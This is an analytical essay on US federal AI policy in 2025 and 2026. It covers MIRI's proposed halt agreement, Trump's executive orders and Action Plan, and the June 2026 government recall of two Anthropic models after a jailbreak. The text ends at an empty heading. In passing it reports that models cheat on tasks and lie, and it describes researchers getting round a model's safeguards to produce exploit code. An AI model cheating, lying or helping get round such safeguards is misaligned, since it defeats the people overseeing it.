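# US federal AI policy in 2025 and 2026 as evidence on whether a near-term halt is possible

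## What a halt is and what it would require of the United States

Since January 2025 the United States government, under President Donald Trump, has tried to speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and remove limits on it. Some researchers and campaigners instead want a halt, meaning a government-enforced stop to the development of AI more capable than a set limit. A full halt would be international. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), and no other country is close. A halt without the United States would therefore leave out the leading developer. The Trump administration does not want a halt, and people who do must judge whether that refusal will outlast the president and his coalition.

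### Why some people want a halt

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment pessimists think that, at the current pace, nobody will work out in time how to make advanced AI safe. Their main fear is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the problem since 2000 and now puts much of its effort into policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of its Technical Governance Team, sets out the argument for a halt. An AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read from those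 weights why a model did something, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers have not yet solved much easier problems, since users still trick models into giving forbidden answers and models still cheat on tasks and lie. On this view, the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the step from manageable systems to superhuman ones might take months or a few years.

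Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, which they treat as a common expert estimate and call an unacceptable risk. The support for this estimate is mixed. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" result if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

### Slowdowns, company pauses and product bans

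A slowdown lets AI keep improving at a lower rate. The forum post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes taking five to ten years to make as much progress as was made in 2025, without ever stopping. Other plans combine a slowdown with a halt. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the research nonprofit AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by managing progress for several years and then halting it for a fixed period. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the plan's dates: a deal in 2029, a joint pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

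A pause by companies lacks government enforcement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can choose on its own, from collective restraint, which binds several at once. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, but the views in the paper are his own. A company that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work, but only until others catch up. If a company quits altogether, the remaining developers still pose the danger.

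The same arithmetic applies to a country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Gan's formal model, a rival six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it learns a good deal from the leader's published and leaked advances and has fewer of them left to learn from as the gap closes. The model's inputs come from a worked scenario rather than from measurement, but neither six nor twelve months is enough for a research problem that might take decades.

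*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies could keep serving their existing models under a halt of the kind MIRI proposes. They would have to stop making better ones. A ban on one product does nearly the opposite, because it takes an existing system off the market and leaves its maker free to train the next one.

MIRI also distinguishes a halt from the ability to impose one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the same team's research agenda, uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A government could build an off switch without having decided to use it, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda presents this as the fallback if a halt is not politically feasible.

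### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft, in fifteen articles, of an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would later join. Its first control is a cap on training, the process that produces a model. The cap applies to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic, in one training run.

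| Operations in the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free, with no report |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when the run further trains a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took more than 10²⁵, and around 30 models had passed that by 2025. The draft would therefore push new training back to less than a tenth of GPT-4's scale, rather than freeze it at the level of today's frontier models (the most capable in existence). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing operations and leave a wide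 margin.

The second control is on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites. The H100 is made by the American company NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training cap. At full capacity, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run on hidden hardware would be slow and awkward. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs.

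Caps on chips and training would not stop progress by themselves, as Finke also notes, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would after five years achieve what today takes 243 times as much computation (3⁵). The draft therefore adds a third control, on research. It bars work on more powerful general training methods, on training spread over many small sites and on better AI chips, but allows research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. This control is probably the hardest to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and keep track of, but concede that a small group with ordinary computers could hide work on a wholly different approach to AI.

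Neither country would have to trust the other, because inspectors would stay at the chip sites and each government would keep using its own intelligence services. Once both governments had agreed to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to open it. The draft provides for violations to be met with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the facilities involved. A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters when it left. The agreement has no end date, and according to the draft, the halt might need to last for decades.

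Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement to halt would require the United States to give up its technological lead and many benefits of better AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They also write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for such an agreement. That sentence was still in the abstract when the paper was published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

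### What Washington would have to do

The president would first have to decide to seek a halt, and then open talks with China. Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to adopt the full agreement at once. They sketch a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and then to binding limits.

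The difficulty of the talks would depend partly on what each side believes, as Carlsmith shows with a simple example. Suppose a government puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, racing looks better than waiting. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the benefits of building first may well not justify that. Both countries could therefore end up holding back or racing, depending partly on what each expects the other to do. Mutual restraint is no longer possible if one government does not believe in the danger at all, because that government will race whatever the other does.

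The third step is to give the agreement legal form. In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but an executive agreement does not (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report). Between these two options, Congress can authorise an executive agreement by ordinary legislation. A two-thirds majority is hard to reach. Hathaway (2008) gives the example of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a small group of opponents had held up in the Senate since 1994. Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, the president must still ratify it, as the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out.

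Fourth, the terms need legal force inside the country. Many treaties and executive agreements require a further act of Congress before American courts can enforce them, according to an older edition of the same report by the Congressional Research Service (2013). A halt would almost certainly need such an act, since it would impose penalties on private companies and researchers. Congress passed one for chemical weapons in 1998. Two constitutional problems would come up early. The government would owe owners compensation for any chips it seized, and a ban on publishing research might violate the First Amendment. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the courts settled the First Amendment question.

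The last step is inspection, which would require federal officials to list the country's chip clusters, admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres and check China's sites in return.

A president who opposes a halt can block nearly all of this alone. He can refuse to negotiate, keep a treaty from the Senate, or leave it unratified after the Senate consents. He can also refuse to make an executive agreement and keep foreign inspectors out. Domestic law is the exception, because Congress can override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could therefore ban large training runs in the United States over his objection, although he would still run the agencies that enforce the ban. Congress could not make him reach a deal with China, so the result would be the one-sided pause that gains six to twelve months.

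A president who wanted a halt would still need Congress to enact the penalties and the Chinese government to agree to any international part of it.

### Near-term, and two readings of the refusal

"Near-term" means before 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Until then, a halt depends on the present administration changing its mind. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a deal, places that deal in 2029.

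On the closed-window reading, the United States will keep refusing a halt after this administration ends, or until it is too late for one. In the first version, rivalry with China and the money already invested in AI would constrain any president. The second version is technical and could hold even if the politics changed. Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads chips more widely, gives states time to build secret facilities and may produce models that can do AI research themselves. If it did, inspectors would have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Gan describes a further problem that would arise after an agreement was signed. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so with each month a country that cheated could reach the frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In his main example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9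 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. He presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumptions.

On the temporary reading, the refusal depends on the current president and coalition and could end when they leave power or after a shock. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement similarly describes the absence of political will as often real "right up until it suddenly isn't". The forum post *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how this change might happen: harms accumulate, supporting the industry becomes politically damaging, and a treaty with China becomes something a government can propose.

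If the window for a halt has closed politically, politicians who owe this president nothing, including the leading Democratic contenders for 2028, should reject a halt as firmly as he does. If the refusal is temporary, there is no reason to expect that, but a serious AI accident or a change of president should move federal policy towards limits on development itself, even with the rivalry and the investment unchanged. If the window has closed, either event should bring tighter security and perhaps more spending, but no such limits.

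## What the written policy says: executive orders and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in its first six months through an executive order, a speech by Vice President JD Vance, and an action plan that came with three more orders. None of these texts discusses a halt, which would defeat their stated goal of American dominance in AI.

### The Biden order and Executive Order 14179

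An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Biden's order as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs and safety tests, but it did not limit how capable a model could be. Federal policy before Trump was therefore also far from a halt, although a government that wanted one would need similar reports.

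Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one item in a long list. The legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* show that he did this through Executive Order 14148. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register 2025), instead links the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he issued on 23 January 2025.

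Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register 2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three senior officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The order is less than two pages long, and the word "safe" occurs in it only once, in the title of Biden's order.

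### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. He argued that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He wanted international rules that help companies create AI, not rules that strangle it.

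This passage comes closer to addressing a halt than any other in the 2025 texts, but Vance was arguing against much milder rules. His examples of bad regulation were European laws on online content and data protection, and he objected on economic grounds, saying that heavy rules protect large incumbents and could kill a young industry. If he rejects rules of that kind, he would presumably reject a halt too. But he did not address the argument that AI might escape human control, so the speech does not settle whether he disbelieves in that danger. In Carlsmith's example, such disbelief would rule out mutual restraint.

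Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges (2025) quotes the second remark in an approving column for The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, and points out that Vance attacked "hostile foreign adversaries" without naming China.

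### The Action Plan and its aim

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (The White House 2025) on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser, signed it. The plan's opening sentence places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan then compares this race to the space race. It also quotes Vance's Paris speech, but applies his words to "onerous regulation", whereas he had spoken of restricting development itself.

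The plan's introduction refers only to "competitors". Later sections name China as a country that is building power plants faster than America, an influence to counter in international bodies, and the maker of models that the government should test for Communist Party talking points. On the day the plan was released, Axios (2025) reported that it focused on beating China and allowed industry to move as fast as it wanted.

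The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. By the usual count, it recommends more than 90 actions, most of them assigned to a named agency. These actions differ a great deal in what they would mean for a halt.

### Actions that would make a halt harder

The AI Action Plan, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, recommends that the government fund research into "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". The MIRI draft agreement would ban this kind of research.

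The AI Action Plan also encourages open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical weights for anyone to download. No government can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

Several actions in the second and third pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, would add to the hardware a halt has to cover. Agencies are to offer federal land for data centres and speed up environmental permits. The Commerce Department is to help companies export complete packages of chips, models and software to allied countries. With chips in more countries, a halt would require inspecting more sites and persuading more governments.

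American diplomats are to oppose "burdensome regulations" in the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies. A halt would probably require talks between Washington and Beijing before it involved any of these bodies, but a government that argues against AI rules in international forums would find it awkward to propose one as strict as a halt.

### Actions with little bearing on a halt

Much of the plan is compatible with either a halt or a race. These parts include retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, apprenticeships for electricians, standards for deepfake evidence in court, and a study of sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. They also include deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk.

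Much of the rest is about getting hospitals, agencies and the armed forces to use AI that already exists. The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would let this use continue, although generals who depend on AI may want better AI.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also write that the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI is "not necessarily the availability of models", and blame slow adoption by large organisations. If they are right, the country could gain a good deal from AI during a halt by making better use of the models it already has. They do not draw this conclusion themselves, and someone who expects far more from future models would not accept it.

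### Actions a halt could use

The plan agrees with alignment pessimists that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and adds that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Scher and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that development should stop. The plan instead proposes a research programme, under the Defense Department's research agency, on interpretability (how a model's internal calculations produce its answers), control and resistance to attack. The stated aim is to let the armed forces rely on AI where lives are at stake. The research would still be useful to a government deciding whether a halt was necessary, or when to end one.

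The AI Action Plan's third pillar assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for national security risks. The listed risks are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security weaknesses, and do not include loss of human control. A halt would need officials who understand frontier models, and the plan proposes hiring them.

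The AI Action Plan's chip measures come closest to the mechanisms in the MIRI draft. Officials are to watch for smuggling, explore features that verify a chip's location, extend export controls to more parts of chipmaking machines, and press allies to adopt the same controls. Intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which the United States would also need to catch cheating under an agreement.

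All of these tools, however, are directed abroad. Location checks are meant to keep American chips out of hostile countries, whereas a halt would also require the United States to account for every large cluster on its own soil and let Chinese inspectors check that account. The same technology could work for this, but the administration has shown no interest in using it that way. Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach if China takes them as proof that Washington wants to keep it behind.

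The testing measures had support from industry. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (The White House 2025), a collection of favourable reactions, the AI company Anthropic welcomed the stronger safety testing and asked for attention to catastrophic risks. The collection also includes praise from oil workers, mining companies and estate agents. The White House chose the quotations, so they don't show how many groups objected, but they do show that the policy has supporters well beyond Silicon Valley.

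### What binds, and what agencies have done

The plan is not an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes. It presents its contents as "policy recommendations", and many of them are only for an agency to "explore" or "consider" something.

The three orders that Trump signed with the AI Action Plan do bind agencies. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes their requirements. One gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance on buying AI models free of ideological bias. Another ordered faster permits for data centres, and the third told the Commerce Department to set up the export programme. Agencies must follow these orders and Executive Order 14179, but only within existing law and with the money Congress provides, and nobody can enforce them in court. None of the four orders would stop a later president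 from seeking a halt.

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center 2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven, had partly carried out 54, and was working on another nine. The Wilson Center could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public records, though some of that work may be secret.

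| Recommendation | Effect on a halt | Public record by 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and remove federal rules that hinder AI | Harder | White House science office asked for comments in September 2025 |
| Offer federal land for data centres | Harder | Energy Department chose four sites in a first round; no data centre finished |
| Export complete AI packages to allies | Harder | 78 applications; no priority package announced |
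| Retrain workers | Little | About $50 million in grants announced |
| Help agencies buy AI | Little | Purchasing tools in operation |
| Test foreign AI models | Useful | CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models |
| Extend export controls on chipmaking | Useful | No major revision of the Biden-era controls |

Agencies did better on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something than on those that depended on construction, new money, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. Anyone who reads the plan as a record of what the government has built would therefore overestimate both the obstacles it has put in the way of a halt and the tools it has created for one. The audit covers only federal action, and private companies can build data centres whether or not the Energy Department finishes its sites.

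### How long executive orders last

A future president could revoke Executive Order 14179 without Congress, as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which lasted just under fifteen months. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group that supports the AI Action Plan, responded to its release by urging Congress to write the policy into law. The Wilson Center also points to Congress as the source of lasting authority.

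This only partly supports the temporary reading. Revoking Trump's orders would at most bring back something like Biden's policy, which required reports but set no limit on development. A halt by executive order would also be as easy to revoke as the orders it replaced, but the MIRI draft assumes a halt might have to last for decades.

Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025, dealt with building AI infrastructure in the United States. Within hours of taking office, Trump scrapped Biden's order on supervising AI companies, but he left this one in force for six months. On the day of the Action Plan, he replaced it with his own order on data centre permits, which pursued a similar aim by other means. A single pair of orders is thin evidence, but it fits the closed-window reading, since presidents of both parties wanted more AI capacity even though they disagreed about safety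 rules.

Some effects of the orders would also outlast them. A new president could end the export programme but could not easily bring back the chips already sold through it.

### David Sacks and the events of 2026

If the policy were the work of one adviser, most obviously Sacks, it might weaken when he left. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project 2026), by a group that campaigns against corporate influence, accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. In January 2026 he warned that the country could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

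Sacks left the White House post on 26 March 2026, when his permitted time as a temporary government employee ran out, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to Reuters. In June he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he was still a top Trump adviser on AI, and he said of fears about the technology, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

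Sacks's old post was still empty on 29 September, when Trump was "very close" to naming a successor, according to a report quoted in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Political Wire 2026). The policy had kept its direction for six months without anyone in the job, which suggests that it depends more on the president than on Sacks, though Sacks was advising Trump throughout.

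In September 2026 Trump also promised not to allow a slowdown and called the fear of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). Two weeks later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order applies the name to AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *AP sources* (PBS News 2026).

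The 2025 documents were a good guide to what the president would say about dominance a year later, but a poorer one to what his government would do when a model alarmed it. In the AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio foresaw that frontier models might soon help with cyberattacks. They proposed testing the models and sharing information about weaknesses, but the plan has no provision for taking an American model away from its users. In March 2026, according to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon". In June, the administration used export controls to restrict access to it.

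Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged in July that the White House's handling of security weaknesses had "veered" from the plan and left markets uncertain. The administration had departed from its own plan within a year, under the same president and with the same stated aim. An alignment pessimist who reads the plan as a promise never to restrict a frontier model is therefore reading too much into it, but restricting one company's product is a much smaller step than limiting what all companies may develop.

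## June 2026: the government forces two AI models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

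### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House argued for weeks about how to respond. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a think tank analysis. Technology companies and other White House officials objected. On 21 May Trump withdrew a draft order, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

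On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Agencies had 60 days to design this voluntary framework. The order states that it authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for the development or release of AI models.

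The legal website Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have created a mandatory licence this way in any case, because he relied on no statute that allows one. CSIS took the order as a sign that accelerationists, who want to speed up AI and remove limits on it, were still in charge, a judgement that looked sound for ten days.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, whose account the law professor Alan Rozenshtein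 relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on the Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling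 a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department usually publishes a rule and takes comments first. But its Bureau of Industry and Security can impose the requirement on a single company immediately and confidentially by sending it an "is informed" letter. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

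Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Because of this "deemed export" rule, the controls also covered foreign engineers in San Francisco.

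The claim that using a model amounts to exporting it is doubtful, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The provision on military intelligence also applies only to listed countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country.

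The government can reply that access might still give away the technology, because rivals can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on its answers. But according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the deemed export rule, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as information needed for cyberattacks.

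Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. By then the letter had already forced both models off the market. A government that wanted to keep a model off for years would have to defend this reading of the law in court.

No other agency had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

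### The disputed danger and the settlement

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a last resort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit.

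Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also reports that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI office, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model over abilities that were already on sale elsewhere. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the letter, so dislike of the company may have played a part. Neither side's account involves an AI system escaping human control, which is what alignment pessimists fear most.

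The two sides settled quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming work. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

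On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, fast warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Bove points out that the company had good reasons to make peace with the government, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and still relied on federal contracts.

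### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access to a small group of organisations whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI made the change at the White House's request. This time the government sent no letter and made no legal threat, at least in public. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

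The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Three days later, officials told a few technology companies that the government would not publish it, though officials also planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Other companies had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they had not seen. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments.

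Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

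### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the full argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now sets the standards for the most capable models, decides who gets them early and approves the date of public release. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that other companies will treat a White House request as an order after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

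People with quite different politics agree with much of this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a licensing regime behind closed doors that was more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

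The argument is well supported for the events of June and July, when two of the leading American developers could not offer a new model to the public until officials agreed, but less so as a description of a system. No published rule requires a company to ask first, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that declined to ask would face a letter like Lutnick's. Conner plausibly infers that OpenAI complied because it feared such a letter, but OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step towards a repeatable process.

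Several of the critics want this power put into law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, and Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Five senators also asked for a statute in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but their reason had little to do with a halt. They worried that an unpredictable process would push customers towards Chinese models.

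### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the same government had punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would accept no restrictions, and it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the military shut a supplier out of its contracts. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work soon after Anthropic's talks broke down.

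Rozenshtein thought the designation legally dubious, and the courts have split over it. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

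Anthropic's limits applied to military use of AI and would not have slowed AI development. The dispute still helps explain why the government forced the two models off the market in June, because in both cases the administration insisted that it, not the company, should decide what happens to a powerful model. A government with that attitude will restrict a model when it sees a threat to national security, and will also penalise a developer for restraint it did not ask for.

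### How far this was from a halt

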